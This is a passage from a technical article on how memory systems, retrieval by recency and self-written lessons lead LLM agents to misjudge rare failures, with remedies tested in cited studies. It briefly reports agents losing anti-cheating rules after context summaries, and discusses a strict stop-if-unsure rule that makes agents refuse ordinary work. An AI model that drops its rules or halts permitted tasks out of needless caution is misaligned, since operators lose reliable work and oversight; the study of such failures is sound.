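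An agent can lose its standing instructions in the same way. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents three rules against cheating and programming tasks so long that the agents had to replace their context with a summary, sometimes many times. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. In sessions with real users, summaries dropped instructions about how to work (such as "Always make a backup before a large update") or what not to do about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

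### Retrieval by age

Many search programs rank entries partly by age. An influential early formula comes from *Generative Agents* (2023), which describes a simulated town whose characters ran on ChatGPT. It adds up three scores, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

score = recency + importance + relevance

The recency score falls by 0.5% for every simulated hour since the agent last retrieved the entry, or about 11% a day. The importance score is the model's rating of the event, from 1 (mundane) to 10 (momentous). The relevance score measures how closely the entry's meaning matches the current situation.

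Suppose the database agent uses this formula on night 101 and has retrieved none of its entries since saving them. The model rated the importance of clean updates 2, failed updates 6 and an old, unrelated outage 10, which rescale to 0, 0.5 and 1. The table omits relevance because all the entries about updates are equally relevant.

| Entry | Recency | Importance | Sum | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
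| Night 100, clean | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Night 95, clean | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 | 6 |
| Night 70, failed | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 7 |
| Night 12, failed | 0.00 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 8 |
| Night 94, clean | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 9 |

If the search returns five entries, the agent sees five nights without a failure, but if it returns eight, the agent sees two failures, which suggests a failure rate of 25% instead of 2%. The number of entries retrieved can therefore determine whether the agent underweights or overweights the failures, even if the model gives equal weight to everything it reads.

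Retrieving an entry also resets its recency, so a failure that the agent reads every night still counts as recent, while one that narrowly misses being retrieved keeps dropping in the ranking.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a newer formula that combines similarity and recency but has no term for importance. Under it, the failure on night 70 would rank below all thirty clean nights that followed. The guide justifies the decay on the grounds that users' preferences change. It recommends a slower decay for fields such as law and medicine, where facts last, and that reasoning also applies to a stable failure rate.

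Other systems try to limit the damage. *MEMTIER* (2026) removes the age penalty from entries whose wording strongly matches the query. This could help an agent retrieve an old failure stored among unrelated entries, but it would help less in a nightly log where every entry uses nearly the same words. *Caching for the Future* (2026) reports that applying one decay rate to all memories scored slightly worse on a measure of generalisation than ignoring age, because it also penalised memories that were still valid. The paper recommends applying decay only to kinds of information that go out of date.

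Once an agent's memory system deletes an entry, the agent can't recover it. *FadeMem* (2026) describes a system that deletes entries when their strength falls below a threshold or when they go unused for too long, although important entries fade more slowly. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) warns that aggressive deletion can erase rare but essential knowledge.

A test of average performance may not reveal that loss. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) had an agent answer 2,392 questions about health records. Deleting the entries it had rarely retrieved cut its memory from 1,012 entries to 302, and its accuracy stayed at 39%. If one of the deleted entries had been essential for a single question, the average would hardly have changed.

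### Copying earlier runs

Xiong and colleagues also found that when a new task closely resembles a stored one, an agent's output tends to resemble the stored output, which they call experience-following. They saw it in the health-records agent, a driving agent and an agent that identifies network attacks, mostly using GPT-4o mini. Similar tasks often have similar answers, so some resemblance would appear even if the agents copied nothing.

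There is better evidence that stored mistakes lower an agent's accuracy. The health-records agent answered 17% of questions correctly with a fixed memory of 100 examples. When it added every run to its memory, including those with wrong answers, its accuracy fell to 13%. When it added only runs whose answers matched the known ones, its accuracy rose to 39%.

That filter worked because the researchers could check whether each answer was correct. A filter that checked only whether the nightly update had succeeded would also keep the nights when the agent skipped the backup and nothing went wrong. Because the job is the same every night, each of those nights would closely match the next run.

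*Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) shows copying more directly. In one test, an agent scheduled a calendar event, listing the participants in a field called "attendees". The service then renamed the field "guests" without notice, and ignored the old name without reporting an error. Across several such changes and six models, agents without experience succeeded 88% to 100% of the time when the documentation was complete. Agents with out-of-date experience succeeded only 26% to 49% of the time, and the rate was 49% even when the tool definition included the new name or value.

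The success rate after a change fell as agents gained experience, from 46% with one earlier task to 33% with three and 26% with ten. Experienced agents searched the documentation before their first attempt in at most 6% of runs.

The agents kept relying on past successes when newer information contradicted them, so this isn't recency. A long series of clean nights could likewise lead the database agent to repeat its usual choice without checking the log. It might then skip the backup even if it would have weighted the old failures correctly had it looked them up.

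### Lessons written after bad luck

Memory can also mislead an agent whose earlier decision was sound but unlucky. In October 2026, Nakayashiki tested this with 256 synthetic tasks, such as exporting sales records or sending invoices. For each task, the agent had two tools that did the same job at the same cost. A log gave each tool's success rate over its last 180 to 365 runs. The better tool had succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%, with a gap of at least 15 percentage points.

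A model first read a scripted run in which an agent used one of the tools and either succeeded or hit a temporary error, then wrote a lesson from it following ReasoningBank's instructions. A new session of the same model then saw the log, the result of the scripted run and one memory entry, and chose which tool to call first. The entry was the lesson, a lesson from the same run with the opposite outcome, an irrelevant note, or a bare order to use the worse tool. Eleven current models gave about 90,000 answers, and Nakayashiki decided on the analysis before collecting them.

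A single failure should barely affect this choice. In a sample task, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs and the worse one in 145 of 240. One more failure lowers the better tool's rate from 84.2% to 83.8%, still far above the other's 60.4%. The table shows how often the models chose the worse tool.

| Previous run | Lesson from that run | Lesson from the opposite outcome | Irrelevant note | Order to use the worse tool |
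|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better tool succeeded | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 15.0% |
| Better tool failed | 11.6% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 17.6% |
| Worse tool succeeded | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 12.0% |
| Worse tool failed | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 11.2% |

The latest failure alone hardly changed these models' choices. When they had information that the better tool had just failed, but only an irrelevant note in memory, they chose the worse tool 0.4% of the time. That rate rose to 11.6% when the note was replaced with the lesson written from that failure. When the same lesson followed a success, the rate was only 0.2%, so the lesson had little effect without the failure.

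By contrast, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash followed the latest outcome closely in the repeated-choice test. The log may explain much of the difference, because it gave these newer models the success rates directly. It's also unclear whether they followed the lesson's advice or reacted to reading about the failure twice. A memory entry that recorded the failure without advice would help distinguish between these possibilities.

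The lessons Nakayashiki prints suggest how the mistake can happen. Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that if one tool fails, the agent should immediately try the other in the same run. This is reasonable advice, but the new session used it to choose the first tool for the next run. Grok 4.7 called the historical success rate "a weak tie-break, not a health check". Claude Opus 5.5 instead wrote that one failure was "expected variance" and recommended keeping the better tool.

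*MemGuard* (2026) also reports overgeneralised lessons. In an audit of 200 memories selected from failed web tasks because they looked risky, overgeneralised warnings were among the most common problems.

#### Differences between models and revised instructions

ReasoningBank has separate instructions for successes and failures. After a failure, the model has to explain why the run failed and how to prevent that next time, which implies that the agent did something wrong. Nakayashiki tested two changes. One added a note telling the model to judge the decision by what the agent knew before the outcome. The other used a single instruction for both successes and failures, and let the model answer that nothing needed to change. The table shows how often each model chose the worse tool after the better one had failed.

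| Model | Irrelevant note | Original instruction | Added note | Single instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0% | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0% | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 0% | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
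| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4.3% | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| Average of all 11 | 0.4% | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% |

The single instruction worked best on average, but it changed two things at once, so it isn't clear which helped. Neither change did much for Mistral Large 4. All the failures in the study were temporary, so the revised instructions might keep an agent from learning that a tool is permanently broken.

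These results would be hard to predict from the lessons' wording or from a simpler test. Claude Opus 5.5 named the worse tool in 67% of its lessons about the better tool's failure but never chose that tool. Grok 4.7 chose the worse tool 10.5% of the time, although none of its lessons about the better tool's failure named it. Kimi K3 never followed a simple instruction to use the worse tool, but its own lesson led it to use that tool in 12.5% of runs.

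The models also made fewer mistakes in the half of the tasks where the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events. The lesson's effect was 4.2 percentage points in those tasks and 18.1 in the others. Without that statement, a failure could be reasonable evidence that the tool was still broken, so only the smaller effect is clearly an error. The tasks in the two halves differed, which may explain some of the gap.

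#### Overreaction and neglect

All of these mistakes came from giving one failure too much weight, so they aren't evidence that models neglect rare disasters. Even the better tool failed in 7% to 20% of runs, and a failure only meant that someone had to repeat the job by hand. If the database agent overreacted in this way to the failure on night 70, it would correctly make a backup.

The worse tool's lucky success is more like a skipped backup, because an unsound decision turned out well in both cases. The lesson from that success made almost no difference. Models chose the worse tool 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% without it. But they read only one lesson, and the log showed that the worse tool had failed dozens of times. The result might be different for an agent that has no log and has saved a lesson from each of thirty nights when nothing went wrong.

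The instructions in *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) tell the model not to write a failure lesson just because an appropriate action got an unhelpful response, or a success lesson just because an inappropriate action got a useful one. To apply the second rule to a skipped backup, the model would need to know the failure rate and the cost of a repair.

### The order of earlier tasks

An agent's memory also depends on the order of its tasks. Ye and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini on the 812 web-browsing tasks in the WebArena benchmark. Without memory, it completed 54.8% of them. With ReasoningBank and the tasks in their usual order, roughly from easy to hard, it completed 56.3%, a gain small enough to be due to chance. When the researchers shuffled the tasks, ReasoningBank instead lowered the success rate by an average of 4.5 percentage points.

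Early memories can have the most influence. On some map tasks, the website failed to load, so the agent estimated distances with a formula for the shortest path between two points on a sphere. The estimate was occasionally right, and the agent saved the method as a lesson. The earlier it saved the method, the more often it retrieved and used it later. Unlike in Nakayashiki's experiment, a lucky success spread to later tasks, perhaps because the agent had no log of how often the method worked.

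Other results on the effect of order are mixed. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), three learning methods each ranked first under a different order of the same five episodes. *Evo-Memory* (2025) reports that agents which kept refining their memories performed well whether tasks went from easy to hard or hard to easy.

These studies show whether order matters, but they don't isolate the weight of recent episodes. A tester could do that by repeating the earlier reordering test, in which one update fails on night 3, 25 or 48. The agent would have the complete log in one version and only its memory of those nights in the other. If the position of the failure affects the choice only when the agent relies on its memory, the memory system is the likely cause.

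The agent should write these memories itself. Xu and colleagues found that, after a tool change, agents succeeded 88% of the time if researchers had written their history and included a step for checking the result, but only 46% of the time if the agents had completed the earlier task themselves. As in the protection tests, the tester should score the backup decisions directly, since *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (2026) notes that the effect of a single entry can rarely be distinguished from noise in a few hundred episodes.

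## Reducing the error with reasoning, better records and stated odds

A good remedy makes an agent weigh its evidence better, not simply act more cautiously. If a new prompt raises the database agent's backup rate from 40% to 90%, the agent may have started to take old failures into account, or it may now back up more often whatever the log contains. Four test logs can show which explanation is right. The agent reads each log in a fresh conversation, and a repair always costs $5,000.

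| Log | Price of a backup | Expected repair cost without one | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 failures in 100 nights, both early | $40 | $100 | Back up |
| 2 failures in 100 nights, both late | $40 | $100 | Back up |
| 2 failures in 1,000 nights | $40 | $10 | Skip |
| 2 failures in 100 nights | $500 | $100 | Skip |

If an agent overweights recent nights, a successful remedy raises the backup rate for the first log but not for the last two. With 50 conversations before the remedy and 50 after, the margin of error is about 19 percentage points, so a rise from 40% to 60% barely exceeds it. With 200 before and 200 after, the margin is about 10 points.

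The tester should score what the agent does as well as the risk it reports, because the two can conflict. *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (Zheng, 2026) describes a GPT model whose investment advice contradicted its own optimistic estimate of a stock.

### Room to reason

The easiest change is to let the model work through the log before it answers, or to switch to a reasoning model. The added cost is small when the stakes are high. Each wrongly skipped backup costs $60 on average, so reasoning that adds 10 cents to each decision breaks even if it prevents one such mistake every 600 nights.

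Ge and colleagues provide the broadest comparison of reasoning and conversational models. They gave 20 models and 360 people in the United States questions based on three pairs of gambles:

| Option A | Option B | Expected value, A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 with probability 0.33, else 0 | 96 with probability 0.34, else 0 | 33 and 32.64 |
| 5,000 with probability 0.8, else 0 | 3,500 for sure | 4,000 and 3,500 |
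| 7 with probability 0.1, else 0 | 4 with probability 0.2, else 0 | 0.7 and 0.8 |

Each pair of options appeared as gains and as losses, with either stated odds or a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs for each option. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 chose similarly in both formats and stayed close to expected value. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices differed somewhat more between formats. The conversational models' choices differed greatly, and their choices from lists were much further from expected value.

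Short lists can be misleading, so a model that changes its choice isn't always making an error. In the third pair, the worse option looks better 41% of the time when the list has 20 payoffs from each option. But GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 read the same lists, so misleading lists can't explain why the conversational models changed so much more than they did.

#### Overweighting instead of underweighting

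Ge and colleagues also estimated how each model weighted probabilities, using a standard formula from prospect theory:

w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

When g is 1, a 10% chance counts as 10%. Small probabilities get too much weight when g is below 1 and too little when it is above 1. The study calls this number γ, but it is not the discount factor. The last column shows the weight the formula gives a 10% chance.

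| Player | g, stated odds | g, lists of payoffs | What a 10% chance counts as, lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 0.99 | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.89 | 0.82 | 14% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.17 | 0.74 | 16% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.82 | 0.72 | 16% |
| People | 0.79 | 0.92 | 12% |

Three of the four conversational models in the table overweighted small probabilities when given lists. Horowitz and Plonsky found the opposite with GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. But Ge's models received a finished history, whereas Horowitz and Plonsky's received each result as it came. A model could handle a finished history well and still choose the most recent winner when results arrive one at a time.

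The estimates of g are also imprecise, because quite different values can describe nearly the same choices. With stated odds, GPT-5.1 had a g of 0.81 and the open model Olmo-3-32B-Think had a g of 1.16, although both mostly chose by expected value. The formula also ignores the order of the payoffs, so it can't show whether reasoning reduces recency. The earlier finding by Guiomar and colleagues that extended reasoning usually brought a model's memory parameter closer to equal weighting is better evidence on that question.

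#### Where reasoning falls short

Training a model to reason doesn't guarantee that its choices will be as stable as GPT-5.1's. Nearly all the open reasoning models in Ge's study changed their choices considerably when lists of payoffs replaced stated odds. Models with 30 billion or more parameters shifted more than those with about 7 billion, although the larger models stayed closer to expected value. Ge and colleagues limited answers to 1,024 tokens, which may have contributed to these shifts by leaving too little room to tally 200 payoffs.

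Asking for an explanation is a weaker remedy. A one-sentence explanation brought most conversational models closer to expected value, but a mathematical explanation often helped less, and both kinds moved Claude Haiku 4.5 further away. The prompt didn't specify whether to explain before or after choosing. An explanation given after the choice can't improve it, so an operator should ask for the reasoning first.

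Reasoning also helps more with using evidence than with collecting it. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (Guiomar et al., February 2026 version), the button-finding study, measures the two skills separately by calculating how well an ideal player would have done with the same evidence. Extended reasoning greatly improved the models' final answers but only slightly improved their choice of which buttons to test. Only the reasoning models did better when games had more rounds and so provided more evidence, which suggests that a longer log may not help other models.

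The database agent learns whether an update failed no matter what it chose, so it doesn't have to make particular choices to collect evidence. An agent that dropped a supplier after one late delivery has to order from that supplier again to learn more about it, and more reasoning may not lead it to do so. A rule that sends every twentieth order to that supplier would be more dependable.

#### Telling a model to be rational

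Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, tested whether instructions alone could make 12 models from 2022 to 2024 more rational. When they told the model in one sentence to think of itself as a rational investor who maximises expected utility, the share of rational answers rose by 4.3 percentage points on questions about preferences and 3.3 points on questions about beliefs.

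Longer instructions did no better than the single sentence. On three questions about risky choices, adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility gave no improvement. Adding a summary of prospect theory, with an instruction to avoid the mistakes it described, lowered the share of rational answers by about 29 points. GPT-4o had written that summary and wrongly attributed insurance buying to the underweighting of moderate and high probabilities, whereas prospect theory attributes it to the overweighting of small ones.

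This kind of warning could especially harm an agent that learns from a log. If an operator tells the database agent that people overweight small probabilities, the agent might correct for an error it isn't making and skip more backups.

### Counts and averages instead of a list

If a model miscounts a long log, a program can do the counting, as it has for several years in research on repeated choice. *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) concludes that processing the history before the model reads it was crucial for getting models to explore. The prompts in *EVOLvE* (2024) replace the list of past rewards with each option's average reward and the number of times the agent chose it. One version adds an algorithm's score for how much the agent could still learn from each option.

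These studies tested exploration, not rare losses, and a summary that helps with exploration can be unhelpful for rare losses. In *Super‐Underweighting of Rare Events with Repeated Descriptive Summaries*, Yechiam, Rakow and Newell (2015) gave people repeated summaries of past outcomes as those people chose between safe and risky options. The summaries made people underweight rare events even more in all three experiments.

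Yechiam and colleagues suggest that people respond to how often events happen. A summary such as "98 of 100 updates succeeded" is accurate, but it makes skipping the backup look like the choice that nearly always works. A model that picks whichever option wins most often would skip the backup whether it saw the summary or the full log. The summary therefore needs to include how much damage the failures caused.

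| Line in the database agent's summary | Mistake it should prevent |
|---|---|
| 2 failures in 100 nights, on nights 12 and 70 | Overlooking old failures |
| Average repair cost without a backup: $100 a night; price of a backup: $40 | Counting how often skipping works but not what a failure costs |
| Nights 1–50: 1 failure; nights 51–100: 1 failure | Missing a real change in the odds |

The second line can understate the risk if the agent made backups on some nights. If the backup on night 70 had reduced the damage to $100, a program that averaged the actual bills would report $51 a night, and a longer run of protected failures would make the risk look even smaller. The program should count every failure at the full $5,000, even if a backup limited the damage.

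Summaries can also miss problems, because a program counts only what it was written to count. If an update finishes normally but corrupts a few hundred customer records, a tally of failed updates will leave it out. The agent should therefore still be able to open the full log, although the log's layout can also change a model's choices, as the comparison of chats and logs showed.

The tester can check a summary with the first two test logs, which now differ only in the dates of the failures. If the agent used to skip the backup when the failures were early and now makes one in both cases, the summary has corrected the order effect. If the agent skips the backup in both cases, it has some other reason.

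A tester can also compare a summary that has only the failure count with one that adds the average cost. If the agent makes fewer backups with the count alone than with the full log, it is reacting to summaries as Yechiam's participants did.

### Information that experience can't supply

Even a perfect summary can't include a failure that hasn't happened yet, and a short clean record is weak evidence of a low failure rate. If the failure rate were 9%, the agent would still see thirty clean nights in a row about 6% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.8%, where the backup stops being worthwhile, the agent would need 373 clean nights in a row.

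#### Stating the odds

The operator can make up for a short record by stating the failure rate, if anyone knows it. Ge's results support this for conversational models, whose choices were closer to expected value with stated odds than with lists. A simple way to combine outside evidence with the agent's own record is to add them together:

estimated failure rate = (F + f) / (N + n)

The agent can estimate the failure rate by adding the failures on similar databases to those in its own record, then dividing by the total number of nights. Suppose similar databases failed 10 times in 500 nights, and the agent can see only its own last 30 nights, all without a failure. Its own record gives a failure rate of zero, but the combined estimate is 10/530, or 1.9%, so it should make the backup. The estimate would fall below 0.8% only after more than 750 nights without a failure.

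The prompt should repeat the stated odds before every decision. In the experiment that Erev and Marx describe, people who had read the exact odds of a gamble still chose differently once they began to see outcomes, and a model might do the same.

Information about how outcomes arise doesn't always help. Bini and colleagues showed models a chart of 40 past values of a random series and asked them to predict the next ones. Each value followed the rule

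xₜ = μ + ρxₜ₋₁ + εₜ

where μ is a constant, εₜ is random noise, and ρ is how much of the previous value carries over. When ρ is 0, the latest value contains no information about the next one. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash predicted as if ρ were higher than it was, which means they gave the latest value too much weight. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro predicted the next value about correctly when the prompt said only that the process was stable. But when it also gave the formula, without the value of ρ, they too gave the latest value too much weight.

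The formula refers to the previous value, which may have led the models to rely on that value. Telling the database agent that "each update has a 2% chance of failing, whatever happened on earlier nights" is probably safer than giving it a technical description of the process. The tester can compare the backup rate with and without that sentence.

#### Pooling the records of many agents

When nobody knows the odds, agents that do the same job can pool their records. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening in each run, and each agent has completed 50 runs. The last column gives the chance that the pooled record shows less than half the true rate.

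| Agents | Runs | Chance of at least one event | Expected number of events | Chance the record shows a rate below 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 39% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 5 | 250 | 92% | 2.5 | 29% |
| 10 | 500 | 99% | 5 | 12% |
| 100 | 5,000 | Almost 100% | 50 | Under 0.1% |

With five agents, the event will probably appear in the record, but the estimated rate is still unreliable, because estimating how often a rare event happens takes many more runs than observing it once.

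These figures are correct only if the runs are independent. If a hundred agents use the same software and a faulty release breaks all their updates on the same night, their 5,000 runs may contain little more information about that kind of failure than 50 nights from one agent. Pooling can also mislead when the agents face different risks. If one database in ten fails on 10% of nights and the others never fail, the pooled rate is 1%, and all ten agents will make backups although only one needs them. A shared record should also give each agent's own counts, along with the software version and anything else that might affect the risk.

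Sharing memories can also spread the hot stove effect from one agent to all of them. If they all avoid a risky supplier after hearing about one late delivery, their pooled record will contain no later deliveries from that supplier.

#### The worst known loss

The record may also understate how bad a failure can be. If repair costs vary and the odds are stable, each failure is equally likely to be the most expensive one, so after n failures the next has a 1/(n + 1) chance of costing more than any before it. For the database agent, which has seen two failures, that chance is one in three.

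The larger the possible loss, the more evidence the agent needs before it can skip the backup. If a failure could cost $50,000 instead of $5,000, a $40 backup would be worthwhile at any failure rate above 0.08%. The agent would then need about 3,700 nights without a failure, or ten years, to show with 95% confidence that the rate was lower. The agent doesn't have to learn this from experience if the operator states the largest loss at any similar system and how often losses of that size occur.

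If the operator gives only the size of the loss, the agent might overreact. The operator can check for this using the test log with two failures in 1,000 nights. If the agent starts making backups in that test after reading about a $50,000 loss never linked to failed updates, the example has made it more cautious than the evidence justifies.

### Rules that don't depend on the agent's estimate

For some losses, the operator may not want to rely on the agent's judgement. The simplest rule is to make protection mandatory. For example, the script that runs the update can exit unless it finds a fresh backup, so that protection doesn't depend on how the agent weights old nights.

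This rule costs $14,600 a year. If the true failure rate is 2%, it saves $21,900 a year on average compared with never making backups. If the rate is only 0.2%, it costs $10,950 a year more than the repairs it prevents. Someone should therefore review the rule once there is enough new evidence, such as a year of records from many similar databases.

#### A cap on the worst losses

A more flexible rule limits the average loss in the worst cases. The operator might require the average loss in the worst 1% of nights to stay below $1,000. With a 2% failure rate and no backup, every night in that worst 1% is a failure, so the average loss is $5,000 and the agent must make the backup. This cap requires a backup at any failure rate above 0.2%, a stricter threshold than the 0.8% set by expected value.

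But a cap fails if it uses the agent's faulty estimate of the failure rate. An agent that puts the rate at 0.1% will calculate that only a tenth of the worst 1% of nights are failures. It then calculates an average loss of $500 for those nights, which is within the cap, so it skips the backup. The calculation should use a pooled failure rate, or a minimum rate that the agent can't lower after a run of clean nights.

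Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested a related method for protecting agents against attacks in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*. The method estimates the worst outcomes of each action and deducts the cost of completed actions from a budget for the whole job. When they replaced the worst-case measure with an average, more attacks succeeded. A tighter budget also blocked more harmless actions, so operators should track how often that happens.

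#### Permission to stop

An agent may take a risk because it assumes it has to finish the job. For example, the database agent might run the update without a backup if there isn't enough disk space for one. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested whether permission to stop would make agents safer. They gave 12 models 144 tasks with deliberately vague instructions and simulated tools, such as banking apps and smart locks. One prompt said the agent could stop at any time. Another required it to stop if it couldn't rule out harm or needed more information.

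Qwen3-32B, which was also one of the 12 models tested, scored every model's safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

| Model | Safety, ordinary prompt | Safety, may stop | Safety, must stop if unsure | Tasks stopped under the strict rule | Helpfulness, ordinary prompt and strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 1.46 | 2.22 | 72% | 1.05 and 1.03 |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.27 | 1.87 | 58% | 1.16 and 0.85 |
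| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 1.75 | 2.11 | 12% | 1.96 and 1.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0% | 0.78 and 0.81 |

Across all 12 models, permission to stop raised safety by an average of 0.17 points, and the strict rule raised it by 0.40. The strict rule lowered helpfulness by only 0.03, but it would probably lower it more in everyday work. Bonagiri and colleagues used tasks designed to go wrong, and most models scored poorly on helpfulness even with the ordinary prompt, so stopping could not lower their scores much. Llama 3.1 8B never stopped, so operators need to test the rule on the model they plan to use.

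Taken literally, the strict rule would also stop the database agent from ever running an update, because the agent can never rule out a failure. A more practical rule would name the condition, for example "stop and ask if you can't make a backup before the update". The tester can check this rule by running the job with and without enough disk space for the backup and seeing whether the agent stops only when there is too little.

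### Training on repeated choices

If prompts and rules aren't enough, a developer can train a model on repeated-choice tasks. *When Greedy Wins* describes this for Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, which learned to choose among five options with random rewards. One training method rewarded the model for matching a standard algorithm that picks the option with the highest sum of its average reward and a bonus:

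bonus = C × √(log t / N)

Here t is the number of choices so far, N is the number of times the agent has chosen that option, and C is a constant. The bonus of a neglected option grows as t increases, so the algorithm eventually tries it again.

Training raised the share of choices in which the 7-billion-parameter model picked the best option from 63% to 86% on average, over 300 choices. But in 6 of its 64 test runs, the trained model never chose the best option again after the halfway point, which never happened with the original model. In its written reasoning, the trained model had replaced log t with log(N + 1), so the bonus of a neglected option stops growing. For an option tried four times, with C set to 0.5, the standard bonus rises from 0.49 after 50 choices to 0.60 after 300, while the model's version stays at 0.32. A few bad early results can then lead the model to abandon a good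 option permanently.

None of these tasks included a rare, severe loss, so the results don't show whether training would lead a model to buy protection. To find out, a developer would need to add such losses to the training tasks and then test the model on runs long enough to contain several of them.
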